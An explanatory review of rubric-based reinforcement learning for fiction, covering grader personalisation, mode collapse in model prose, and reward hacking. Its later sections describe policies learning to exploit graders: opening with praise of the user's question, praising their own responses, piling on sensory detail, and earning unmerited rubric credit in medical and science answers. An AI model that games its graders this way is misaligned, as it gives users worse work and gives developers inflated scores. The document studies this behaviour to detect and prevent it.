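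The system ranked canonical stories above pulp and pulp above machine-written stories, which is some evidence that it detects a real difference. Their average scores on the emotional dimensions were 4.15, 4.04 and 3.36, respectively. No human reader scored the stories for the study, and Wang and Zhou acknowledge that comparison with professional critics is still essential.

### Fitting a grader to one reader

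If readers differ, a trainer could fit the grader to one person, or to a group with similar tastes, instead of looking for a common verdict. There are precedents for choosing a group. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) adopts the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's definition, under which a domain is creative when the people in its field, such as editors and juries, decide what has value rather than applying criteria fixed beforehand. Fein and colleagues trained the LitBench reward models on Reddit votes, so those models are already fitted to one community.

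*Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal et al., 2025) tried to fit a grader to individual experts, using 720 of the expert verdicts from the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, covering five of its 14 questions.

In their method, a model first judges a story given only a label for the expert, then judges it again after reading that expert's explanation. The change between the two judgements, called the "curiosity score", measures how unexpected the explanation was to the model. A second model then receives the story, the question and this score, and predicts whether the expert answered yes or no.

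With a 7-billion-parameter model, the curiosity method's predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with the experts' verdicts. A model of the same size trained to explain its verdicts reached only 0.17, and GPT-5, given one example from the same expert, reached 0.24. The curiosity method had little advantage over a plain classifier that received the story, the question and the expert's label. The classifier reached 0.60 with only 1.5 billion parameters and beat the curiosity method at the two smallest sizes. However, the curiosity method did better than the classifier at every size on a question left out of training, which suggests that it may generalise better.

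These correlations may have little to do with personal taste. A quarter of the stories came from *The New Yorker*, and they passed the five questions 78% of the time on average, against 14% for the stories by language models. Answering yes for every *New Yorker* story and no for every other would therefore give a correlation of about 0.60 with the verdicts, which matches the best result without using any information about the experts. A fairer test would use only the stories on which the experts disagreed.

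Ten experts supplied the verdicts, but the method has only three expert labels, so at least some labels must each cover several people. The curiosity score also depends on the expert's explanation, which a new story doesn't have. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues don't explain what would replace it in training, where every draft is new. They mention using the score as a reward only as future work.

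Even a personalised grader that worked would have drawbacks. Each reader would have to judge many stories before the grader could learn anything, and the trainer would need a separate policy for each reader, or one policy that adapts to a description of the reader. A rise in reward would mean that one person liked the stories more, not necessarily that the writing had improved. A grader fitted to a group needs fewer judgements from each member, but it averages over its members' remaining differences, and someone has to choose the group. A reader's past judgements are also a poor guide to how they would respond to a kind of story they have never read.

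## Originality and the sameness of model prose

A story can seem new to one reader and familiar to another who has read several like it. Originality depends on how a text differs from other texts, so a grader can judge it only by comparing the story with others, such as published books, stories in the grader's training data, or the policy's other drafts.

A measure of originality should count only differences that matter, because a page of shuffled dictionary entries is also unlike any other story. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test called functional diversity, which two responses pass if a user would see the difference between them as meaningful for the task. In creative writing, a different plot, genre, setting or point of view counts, but new wording alone doesn't. When people judged whether pairs of responses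 differed meaningfully, their answers matched 90% of the time across all tasks but 74% of the time on creative writing, which was lower than on most other tasks.

### A hundred copies with full marks

Suppose a policy writes a good story about a piano tuner who is losing his hearing, and the grader gives it 0.9. The policy then writes the story 99 more times with a new name, a different town, or a violin in place of the piano. The grader scores each version separately and gives it 0.9. Every score may be fair, but the average reward is the same as for a hundred different stories of equal quality.

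Most rubric rewards score each response on its own. In Zhao and colleagues' Writer-R1, for example, the grader receives one response and its rubric, so no other draft can affect the score. GRPO compares the drafts in a group, but only by their scores. A pairwise grader receives two drafts, but its task is to choose the better one. RcRL compares drafts on originality in its last stage and kept most of the policy's randomness, but its grader still receives only two drafts at a time.

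Mode collapse happens when a policy's output shrinks to a small region of what it could write. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains why developers may miss it. The reward goes up and each output scores well because the outputs really are good on the qualities the metric covers. The loss of variety shows only when someone measures many outputs together, which most standard training setups don't do.

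The same split between single stories and collections appears when people write with a model's help. In a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, a model's help raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026).

### Why small differences in score matter so much

A standard result shows how strongly training favours high-scoring drafts. This preference can reduce the policy's variety, although a reward that scores each draft without comparing it to others could in principle leave that variety unchanged.

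Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model writes the text y, π(y) the probability that the trained policy writes it, and R(y) its reward. Many methods subtract a penalty of strength b for moving away from the starting model. They look for the policy that maximises

average of R(y) − b × average of log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Both averages are over the texts the policy writes. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

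*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one text to another can't improve the total. The quantity R(y) − b·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must therefore be the same for every text, which gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y) / b)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". If the starting model is equally likely to write two stories, their rewards are 0.8 and 0.7, and b is 0.02, the ratio of their probabilities becomes exp(0.1 / 0.02) = exp(5), or about 148 to 1. On a five-point scale divided by five, as in the earlier examples, a gap of 0.1 is only half a point.

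The next table extends the example to 100 equally likely stories, one scoring 0.8 and the other 99 scoring 0.7.

| Penalty strength b | Odds of the 0.8 story against any one other | Share of all drafts that are the 0.8 story |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 to 1 | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 to 1 | 6.9% |
| 0.02 | 148 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 to 1 | 99.6% |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that as b approaches zero, the policy writes only the highest-reward texts that the starting model could produce.

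The formula also predicts how often a model will use a device that the rubric rewards. Suppose that 10% of the starting model's stories end by returning to an image from the opening, and that a criterion adds 0.1 to the reward for this ending. If the stories are otherwise equal, the best policy with b = 0.02 ends 94% of its stories this way. Readers might admire the ending in one story and tire of it by the tenth, but the criterion would still give it full credit. None of the studies discussed here counted such a device before and after rubric training, so they don't test this prediction.

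Unusual stories also start at a disadvantage. If a conventional story is initially a thousand times as likely as an unusual one, the unusual one has to score about 0.14 higher to become equally likely.

### What the formula leaves open

The formula describes the best possible policy, and a real training run may stop well before reaching it. Training also samples only a few drafts per prompt, and GRPO changes the size of the rewards by dividing by their standard deviation. The ratio of 148 to 1 depends on the chosen values and is not an estimate for any particular model.

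Under the formula, training doesn't have to reduce all good stories to one, because texts with equal rewards keep the relative proportions they had in the starting model. If a grader gave 0.8 to a hundred different good stories, the policy would keep writing all of them. Differences in score cause the narrowing, whether they reflect quality, taste or noise. A rubric that makes fine distinctions among good stories could therefore reduce variety more than one that only separates good from bad. The formula applies to any reward R, not only one based on a rubric.

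The penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, so it preserves only the variety that model has. Imitation training may already have made the starting model repetitive.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward creates the pressure towards collapse, and that the penalty only resists it. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that the policy produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Without a penalty, the two stories would then appear 53% and 47% of the time. To use this method for fiction, a trainer would have to decide when two drafts count as the same outcome. If changing a name were enough to make a draft a new outcome, the hundred stories about the piano tuner would count as a hundred rare outcomes.

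### Elias in the lighthouse

Elias, the lighthouse keeper from Huang and colleagues' samples, also appears when the prompt doesn't mention a lighthouse. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four models five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times each. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo reasoning model.

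Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. The other eight were the names Mara and Elara and the professions clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

To find the source of these words, Hamilton and Mimno then compared the stories with 2,700 contemporary novels and with the training data of OLMo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI has made public. The table gives occurrences per million words.

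| Word | Models' stories | Novels | Fiction in web data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

These figures show a weakness in criteria such as "avoids familiar names and settings". Elias and his lighthouse are clichés of model writing, but a grader can recognise them as clichés only if it has read a lot of that writing. A grader that knew only published fiction could reasonably call them unusual.

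The requests in this study were as open as possible, which probably made the repetition worse than it is in ordinary use. Hamilton and Mimno report similar behaviour with more complex prompts, but they give figures only for the simple ones.

Removing stock words wouldn't necessarily make models' stories less alike. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues showing that these stories reuse the same plot elements even when the wording varies.

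### A million poems

Specific prompts reduce the repetition but do not remove it. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics and had 16 models write 1.1 million poems. Language models also wrote the prompts, in many different wordings, so that no single phrasing would shape the results.

Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other patterns were specific to one model family. Gemma 3 used "plea" in 26% to 53% of its poems, depending on model size, while no other model used it in more than 2%. The Ministral models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

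The models could have varied their rhymes more, since each rhymed at least 3,794 different words somewhere in its poems, counting only rhymes within two lines of each other. But the most common 1% of distinct rhyming pairs accounted for 30.7% to 49.8% of all rhymes, compared with 11.9% in a collection of 1,442 published poems. This comparison is rough because the size of a collection affects the share.

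A reward can reinforce rare choices from this long tail, such as an unusual rhyme that a model uses once in ten thousand poems. But that rhyme will rarely appear in a group of eight drafts.

### How fiction flattens during training

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether stories unfold differently, which counts of words and rhymes don't show. It used four training checkpoints of one 32-billion-parameter OLMo model: the base model, the model after imitation training, the model after Direct Preference Optimization, and the final model after reinforcement learning.

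Researchers cut human stories off after 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of their sentences and had each checkpoint write the rest five times. The stories included 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, 230 that recruited writers wrote from prompts, and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. The researchers also instructed the three trained checkpoints to keep the opening's tone, style and narrative voice.

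To measure thematic movement, Li and colleagues turned each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated the distance from each sentence to the next. They divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. A story that stays with one subject for a while and then jumps to another gets a high value, while one that shifts by about the same amount with each sentence gets a low one.

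| New Yorker continuations | Unevenness of thematic movement | Change from human level | Variance of style between stories (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.105 | – | 1.00 |
| Base model | 0.096 | −8.0% | 6.03 |
| After imitation | 0.089 | −15.1% | 0.84 |
| After preference training | 0.081 | −22.2% | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.081 | −22.2% | 0.52 |

On average, the final model's stories took slightly longer steps from subject to subject than the human stories did, but the model's steps were more alike.

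Post-training also changed the emotional range of the model's prose, taking the share of sentences expressing conflict from well above the human level to well below it. A classifier labelled about 20% of the human sentences as expressing conflict, against 47% for the base model and 7.5% for the final one. Neutral sentences made up 29% of the human text, 13% of the base model's and 45% of the final model's.

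The stylistic differences between the three sources almost disappeared in the final model's continuations. Li and colleagues measured the distance between collections of texts by style alone. The largest distance was 0.61 between two human sources and 0.01 between two sets of the final model's continuations. The model continued stories from *The New Yorker* and from StoryStar in nearly the same style, despite the instruction to match each opening.

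Training also made the model's five continuations of the same opening more alike. Their variation in style fell to 83% of the base model's level after imitation and to about 40% after preference training. These figures compare the model with its own base version, which may be fairer than comparing it with thousands of authors, who naturally differ from one another.

No reader judged the continuations, and Li and colleagues make no claim about their quality. The base model is also an odd standard for variety. Its New Yorker continuations averaged about 500 words in 12 sentences, while the human endings averaged 875 words in 56, so some of its stylistic range may be rambling. It received only the story so far, without instructions, so the change from base model to imitation reflects both training and a new prompt.

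Three other model families changed in the same general direction as OLMo. The trained versions' writing had less conflict and surprise than the base versions' for all three sources, and its thematic movement was more even. The evidence on style was less consistent.

### Which rewards the last stage used

Li and colleagues don't attribute the flattening to a particular reward. They label the last stage "RLVR", for verifiable rewards, which suggests that all of its rewards came from fixed checks. Their appendix names checkpoints from the Olmo 3.1 Instruct series, but their references cite the report on the previous generation.

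The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a broader mixture for the family's Think models, which reason before they answer. Their reinforcement learning used about 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Some rewards came from checks with definite answers and others from a language model grader. The Instruct models had their own training data, so their mixture may have differed. Scoring chat responses with a language model also differs from scoring fiction against a list of literary criteria.

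Whatever the mixture was, the last stage did not measurably flatten the stories further. Thematic movement was 22.2% less uneven than in the human stories both before and after that stage, and the variance of style rose slightly.

This result doesn't rule out reinforcement learning as a cause of sameness in other cases. The last stage may have included too little fiction to affect how the model writes it. Hamilton and Mimno counted 3,408 stories in OLMo 3's reinforcement learning data, compared with 68,674 in its imitation data. The model had also lost much of its variety before this stage, which left less for reinforcement learning to remove. A long run that rewarded only fiction might have a very different effect.

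### Preference data and familiar writing

One explanation for the sameness is that models learn it from post-training data. Hamilton and Mimno found at least one of their eleven words in 3.0% of the stories in OLMo 3's imitation data, 8.0% of those in its preference data and 10.9% of those in its reinforcement learning data. The words appear in a larger share of stories in the later, smaller datasets.

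Even so, fewer than 4% of the post-training stories contained any of the words, compared with 88.3% of the stories that models wrote. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that the words' frequency in the data can't explain the result on its own. They suggest that training may teach models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the post-training stories, and that this leaves lighthouse keepers. They leave this idea for others to test.

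The evidence about preference data is also incomplete, because Hamilton and Mimno counted words only in the preferred response, even where the data included a rejected one. If the rejected stories mention Elias just as often, preference training would not favour the name.

A second explanation is that people prefer familiar writing. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that annotators tend to choose responses that a base model finds more probable, even when the alternatives are equally correct. The formula for the best policy shows how such a taste would compound. Suppose the reward is a text's quality plus a bonus of a × log π₀(y) for familiarity. The best policy is then

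π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + a/b) × exp(quality / b)

If a and b are equal, training squares the starting probabilities. If one of two equally good stories was ten times as likely as the other before training, it becomes a hundred times as likely. In this case, collecting more preferences doesn't help, because a reward model that predicts the annotators perfectly also learns their preference for familiar writing.

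This explanation fits OLMo less well than models trained on human rankings. In the preference data for the Think models, no person chose between the responses. The preferred one always came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. The Instruct models' preference data combined such pairs with pairs judged by language models. Human taste could still have had an indirect effect, since the Qwen models and the judges may have learned it in their own training.

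### Convergence in base models

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the sameness begins before any post-training. They sampled 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests from OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models. The responses were already very similar after imitation training, and the later stages made them only slightly more similar.

They then studied metaphors for time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. They trained a Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion parameters on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors on other topics. None of the examples mentioned the five topics or the images that models usually choose for them. For every topic except hope, the trained model still clearly favoured one image, such as a river for time.

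Next they added one metaphor for each topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the image the model already used most, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the responses. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12%. After a single example comparing time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river. It took five to seven copies of an example to teach the model a food metaphor for time.

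Base models also converged, without further training, after an assistant-style opening. When Fortier and colleagues gave them a plain sentence to complete, their metaphors for time varied and included a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same sentence, the Llama model compared time to a river in 87% of its responses, and OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs.

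These experiments show that imitation training can bring out preferences a base model already has, but it is less clear how much they explain about fiction. "Time is a river" is an old human metaphor, so a base model has had many chances to learn it, but Elias the lighthouse keeper is rare in both novels and web data. Fortier and colleagues found that how often an image occurs in the base model's training data doesn't predict which image becomes the favourite. The favourite could also change between the base model and its trained versions.

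The two studies of OLMo also differ on when most of the convergence happens. Fortier and colleagues found that most of it had happened by the end of imitation training, while Li and colleagues found that continuations of the same opening lost more of their variety in preference training. The results may differ because the first study used short requests of many kinds and the second used fiction. Skobelev and colleagues cite research in which the stage that reduced variety most differed between model families.

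The most plausible account combines these causes. A base model has some strong associations, a request in assistant format triggers them, and later training strengthens whatever the data or the reward favours. The evidence is stronger for the first two steps than for the third, at least for metaphors.

### Do rubric rewards cause it?

None of the studies discussed here isolates rubric rewards as a cause of sameness. A study that did so would train copies of one model on the same fiction prompts with the same algorithm, changing only the reward. It would then generate many stories per prompt from each copy and measure how similar each copy's stories are to one another, within each prompt and preferably across prompts too.

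*RISE-RL* (2026) compares ordinary rubric training with a method that gives the model selective guidance from the rubric while it explores. To measure diversity in creative writing, a grader read six responses to the same prompt together and rated how varied they were on five dimensions. The guided method raised diversity by 5.8% over the starting model, Qwen3-4B, and improved every measure of quality. Ordinary rubric training made coherence and style worse.

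This shows that a model can train on rubrics without losing variety. But both methods use rubrics, so the comparison can't show whether another kind of reward would have preserved more variety. RcRL's results have a similar limit. They also measure randomness in word choice, which can stay high even when every story has the same plot.

Stock names and flat fiction also appear in the output of models whose developers aren't known to have used rubric rewards for fiction, so rubrics can't be the only cause. Still, the exponential formula gives good reason to expect that a strict rubric would make the problem worse.

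### Asking for several different stories

The easiest way to reduce sameness is to change the prompt. Verbalized sampling, a 2025 method, asks the model for a range of responses instead of one. Jain and colleagues developed a related method that also tells the model which kinds of differences matter. For creative writing, the prompt asks it to vary elements such as tone, genre, point of view, theme and structure.

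For the request "Write a metaphor involving time", they plotted the responses by meaning and measured the area covered. With the new prompt, this area was 1.6 times as large for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.7 times for GPT-4o and 3.5 times for Claude 4 Sonnet. This example covers only one request. The method also doesn't change the model, so a user who just asks for a story may still get a character named Elias. A developer could use such prompts to produce more varied drafts for a grader to compare during training.

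### Training for variety

Li and colleagues mention two other methods, which change the objective in preference training. Chung and colleagues (2025) add a term for deviation to preserve more of the model's variation, and Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) build preference pairs that favour rare, high-quality responses. Li and colleagues object that both methods work with words or overall distances between texts, without specifying which features of a story should vary. A model could satisfy such an objective by using new vocabulary while still telling every story at the same even pace. Matthews and Hamilton judge that new post-training methods have so far had little effect on the sameness of model prose.

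*Policy Split* (2026) trains a separate mode of the policy to be more random. In creative writing, this mode produced more varied wording than both the starting model and a strong comparison method. GPT-5 also scored it higher on all five criteria in a rubric, including originality and narrative flow. More variety therefore doesn't have to mean lower scores, although readers might not agree with GPT-5's scores.

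*CreativityNeuro* (2026) adjusts a model's weights directly. On a word-association test of six models, each model's ten most frequent words made up an average of 25.5% of its output, and the method cut this share by 10.2 percentage points. The effect was much smaller on a task with paragraph-length answers, where repetition within a model fell by 5.5%. This second result is the better guide to the method's effect on fiction, because the task is closer to writing fiction.

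Skobelev and colleagues train models by ordinary imitation on data that has the variety they want. They measure repetition by the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical. For longer outputs, they use the average similarity between responses. A model's value divided by the value for people is 1 if the two are equally varied, and higher if the model repeats itself more.

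On three large public opinion surveys, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 before training. After training on enough human answers, all four had ratios close to 1. On programming problems, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, so some models were more varied than people, and training moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions.

They also prove that, in general, the gap between the model's collision probability and the human one can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human distribution and the model's. So as a model gets better at predicting what people write, its variety has to approach theirs.

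Skobelev and colleagues didn't test the method on stories. To apply it to fiction, a developer would need stories by many people for each kind of prompt, so that the model learns a range of answers. The order of training would also matter, because if reinforcement learning against a fixed rubric came afterwards, the exponential formula would apply again, starting from the more varied model.

Training a model to match human variety on one task can also harm its performance on others. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of people's answers to questions from the game show *Family Feud*, and reports that the model lost its creative abilities. The model was very small, and short survey answers are very different from fiction, but the result is still a reason to test a model's stories after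 any such training.

### Scoring drafts together

A more direct remedy would be to show the grader several drafts and reward each one partly for what it adds to the others. Graders seem able to do this. Claude 4 Sonnet's judgements of whether two creative responses were meaningfully different correlated at 0.87 with the majority view of Jain and colleagues' annotators, compared with 0.70 for a simple measure of shared vocabulary. These figures come from only 15 pairs.

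A trainer would still have to choose which texts the grader compares. If the grader compares eight drafts for one prompt, it can penalise them if they all feature a lighthouse. It can't detect that the policy reuses the name Elias across prompts, for a keeper in one story, a baker in another and a judge in a third. To catch that, the reward would need a record of what the policy has written for other prompts. The trainer would have to keep updating that record, because a policy that learns to avoid Elias may settle on another name.

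## Prose that pleases the grader and not the reader

A policy that puts a lighthouse in every story may still write each story well. But training can also make the individual stories worse while their scores rise. This happens when a criterion that was a good guide to quality early in training becomes a bad one as the policy's writing changes.

### A sensory detail in every sentence

Take the criterion "uses specific sensory detail", which most writing teachers would support. This invented passage has one such detail, at the end:

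> Ruth signed the form and slid it back. The nurse asked whether anyone was coming to collect him. Ruth said no. On the bus she found his watch in her coat pocket, still warm.

After long training on the criterion, a policy might write this instead:

> Ruth signed the form with a pen greasy from other people's fingers. The nurse's breath smelled of spearmint as she asked whether anyone was coming to collect him. Ruth said no, her tongue dry as felt. On the cold, diesel-scented bus she found his watch in her coat pocket, still warm.

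In the first passage, the warm watch is the only thing Ruth seems to feel. In the second, it comes after grease, spearmint, felt and diesel, and a reader may hardly notice it, though none of the added details is bad in itself. A grader that correctly applies a criterion for specific sensory detail will score the second passage higher.

Suppose that every draft has ten sentences and n of them contain a sensory detail. The grader's score is n/10. Readers like detail up to a point, and their rating is 1 − ((n − 4)/6)². (Both formulas are invented.)

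| Sentences with a detail | Grader's score | Readers' rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

The policy's first drafts have between one and four details. The grader ranks these drafts exactly as readers would, so a developer who tested it on them would find perfect agreement. Each update makes more detailed drafts more likely, until the drafts have between six and ten details. The grader ranks these in exactly the opposite order from readers, so the training that at first improved the stories now makes them worse.

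A saturation rule could stop the reward from rising after the fourth sensory detail, but four is the right number only for this story. A scene in a perfumer's workshop might need a detail in every sentence, and a story told in telegrams might need none. The criterion "uses sensory detail only where it matters" would suit all three, but it leaves the grader to decide where sensory detail matters.

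Random errors in scoring matter less than a consistent preference like this one, though they matter more as training goes on. If quality and error vary independently and both follow a normal distribution, the average share of a high-scoring draft's lead that comes from error is

variance of error / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If quality has a variance of 1 and the grader's error has a variance of 0.25, error makes up 20% of the variance in scores. If the drafts become more alike and the variance of quality falls to 0.1, error makes up 71%. Random errors largely cancel out because they favour different things in different rounds, but if the grader consistently rewards ornament, the policy learns to produce it.

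### Rubicon's rubric against tricks

Huang and colleagues found reward hacking early in Rubicon's training. In runs that concentrated on a few abilities, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. They consider creative and empathetic tasks especially prone to reward hacking. They examined the responses with unusually high rewards, sorted the recurring tricks into types, and wrote an extra rubric against them for the later stages of training.

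The extra rubric gives a zero to any response that opens with praise, such as calling the user's question a great one, or that evaluates itself, such as in a closing note that says the response is well structured. The zero applies whatever the response's other merits. Huang and colleagues report that the sudden jumps in reward stopped and that they could train for longer, but they give no figures.

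Moonshot's rules for Kimi K2 forbid the same two habits, so both are probably common results of training with model graders. They are also easy to catch, because they take a few fixed forms and rarely belong in a story. (An exception would be a narrator who assures a court that "this document is complete and accurate", which fits one of the patterns that the rubric tells the grader to look for.)

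The second passage about Ruth would easily pass this rubric. Huang and colleagues could only write rules against tricks they had noticed, and a policy may find new ones later. Anyone who reads a response will notice that it praises the question, but too much sensory detail can pass for good writing until someone has read several pages of it.

### A controlled test in medicine and science

*RubricArmor* cites earlier research in which training against a learned reward model eventually lowered the score from a better reward model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026, International Conference on Machine Learning) looks for the same pattern with rubrics. It separates two causes, a grader that misapplies the rubric and a rubric that leaves something out.

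Researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and scientific questions, with a separate rubric for each question. In each field they ran the training twice, changing only the grader from a weaker model (GPT-4o-mini) to a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then scored the same answers with the same rubrics, but their scores were not used in training.

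Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues listed the criteria that the training grader had just begun to accept as met. They then calculated what they call the exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = weight of newly accepted criteria that all three reference models reject / weight of all newly accepted criteria

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
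| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weaker grader, the model was mostly learning to get credit it didn't deserve. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, this model did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger grader was still improving when training ended.

The two graders made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the grader gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer implied or left out. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific point.

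Better grading did not solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three reference models compare the original medical model with the one trained using the stronger grader. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. In science, overall quality fell by 0.31 points after training with the stronger grader, compared with 1.65 with the weaker one, but the model trained with the stronger grader still won only 37.6% of comparisons without a rubric.

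The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly listed things to include. Criteria that reward including a fact, a disclaimer or a format carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria against errors and unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the answers went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to meeting 42.5%, but met a slightly smaller share of the second. They also grew longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is much easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it can go wrong.

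They also note that these links are correlations. They did not train with rebalanced rubrics to see whether the losses disappeared, and they ran each configuration only once. All the evaluators in the comparison were language models too, although the reference models had agreed with medical and scientific experts about as closely as experts agree with one another.

### How much of this applies to fiction

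Rubrics for fiction probably have the same imbalance between things to include and things to avoid. Plot, tension, dialogue and atmosphere, four of RcRL's thirteen criteria, are things a story can have more of. A rubric can also forbid clichés and purple prose, but no list can cover every way a story can fail. The second passage about Ruth has the same fault as the medical answers, which were more complete but less concise.

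One of the grading errors, giving credit for something the text only implies, may not be an error in fiction. A grader shouldn't credit a medical answer that only implies a drug's side effects, but a story may be better for only implying a widower's grief. If a developer made the grader stricter by requiring explicit evidence for every criterion, as one would in medicine, the policy might learn to state feelings that were better left implied.

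The problem is also harder to detect in creative writing. The medical study detected it using graders who had no rubric. On closely matched pieces of creative writing, such graders have done only modestly better than chance, so they might miss a decline or report one that readers don't see. The nearest result in fiction is Motwani and colleagues' run with a fixed rubric, in which the win rate stopped improving but did not collapse the way it did in medicine.

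Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a check that doesn't need another grader. The policy writes answers with the rubric in front of it, and the researchers then calculate how probable it finds the same answers when it sees only the question:

gap = average per token of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question, rubric)]

The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write as if it could always see the rubric. In all four runs, the gap had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the reference models' scores and peaked within 100 steps of when they did. The training grader's scores kept rising almost to the end of every run, even when the reference models' scores had begun to fall.

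A fiction trainer could use this check to detect when the policy has stopped learning from the rubric, but not to find a fault in the rubric. A policy shown the criterion "uses specific sensory detail" would probably also fill every sentence with smells, so the gap would close even as the stories got worse.

### Repairing the grader or the rubric

Some proposed remedies have the same blind spot. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines reward hacking as learning to cater to the training grader, and measures it by how much higher that grader scores the policy than a stronger grader does using the same rubric. Both graders would give the second passage about Ruth the same score, since any competent grader would find the details.

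The method, which *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises, leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the policy never trains on the same rubric twice. This could make it harder to exploit one particular combination of criteria. But whenever the criterion for sensory detail returned, it would reward the same excess, and no step would penalise it. *RubricArmor* itself aims to repair a rubric's faults before training begins, which suits this problem better, provided someone can find the fault before a policy exploits it.

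In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately give the grader a known bias so that they can see when the policy begins to exploit it. They then compare biases by how easily a policy discovers them and how far it can exploit them. Someone could test the sensory example this way by giving a fiction grader a slight bias toward ornate prose and asking readers to judge the stories at intervals during training.

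### Heilig's tests of literary nonsense

The best-known claim that a commercial model learned to write for graders comes from Christoph Heilig, who leads a research group on narrative perspective in early Christian stories at LMU Munich. In an analysis published in August 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, he argued that the model's stories imitated literary style but often made no sense, and that other language models rated them highly anyway. He concluded that OpenAI had optimised GPT-5 to write text that language models would approve of, whether or not people found it coherent.

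*ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an Agence France-Presse report in The Star, describes how he tested the models' taste more directly in 2026. He began with three plain sentences about a man who notices a surveillance camera while walking along a street in the rain. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked GPT models to rate their literary quality out of ten. He repeated the tests many times.

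The most extreme versions were close to meaningless. One included the phrase "corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void". Heilig found that the models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, consistently rated such nonsense above plainer text, even when they reasoned before answering. Adding nonsense to an argument also sometimes raised and sometimes lowered GPT's rating of the argument. If a grader behaves this way in training, ornament could affect its scores on criteria unrelated to style.

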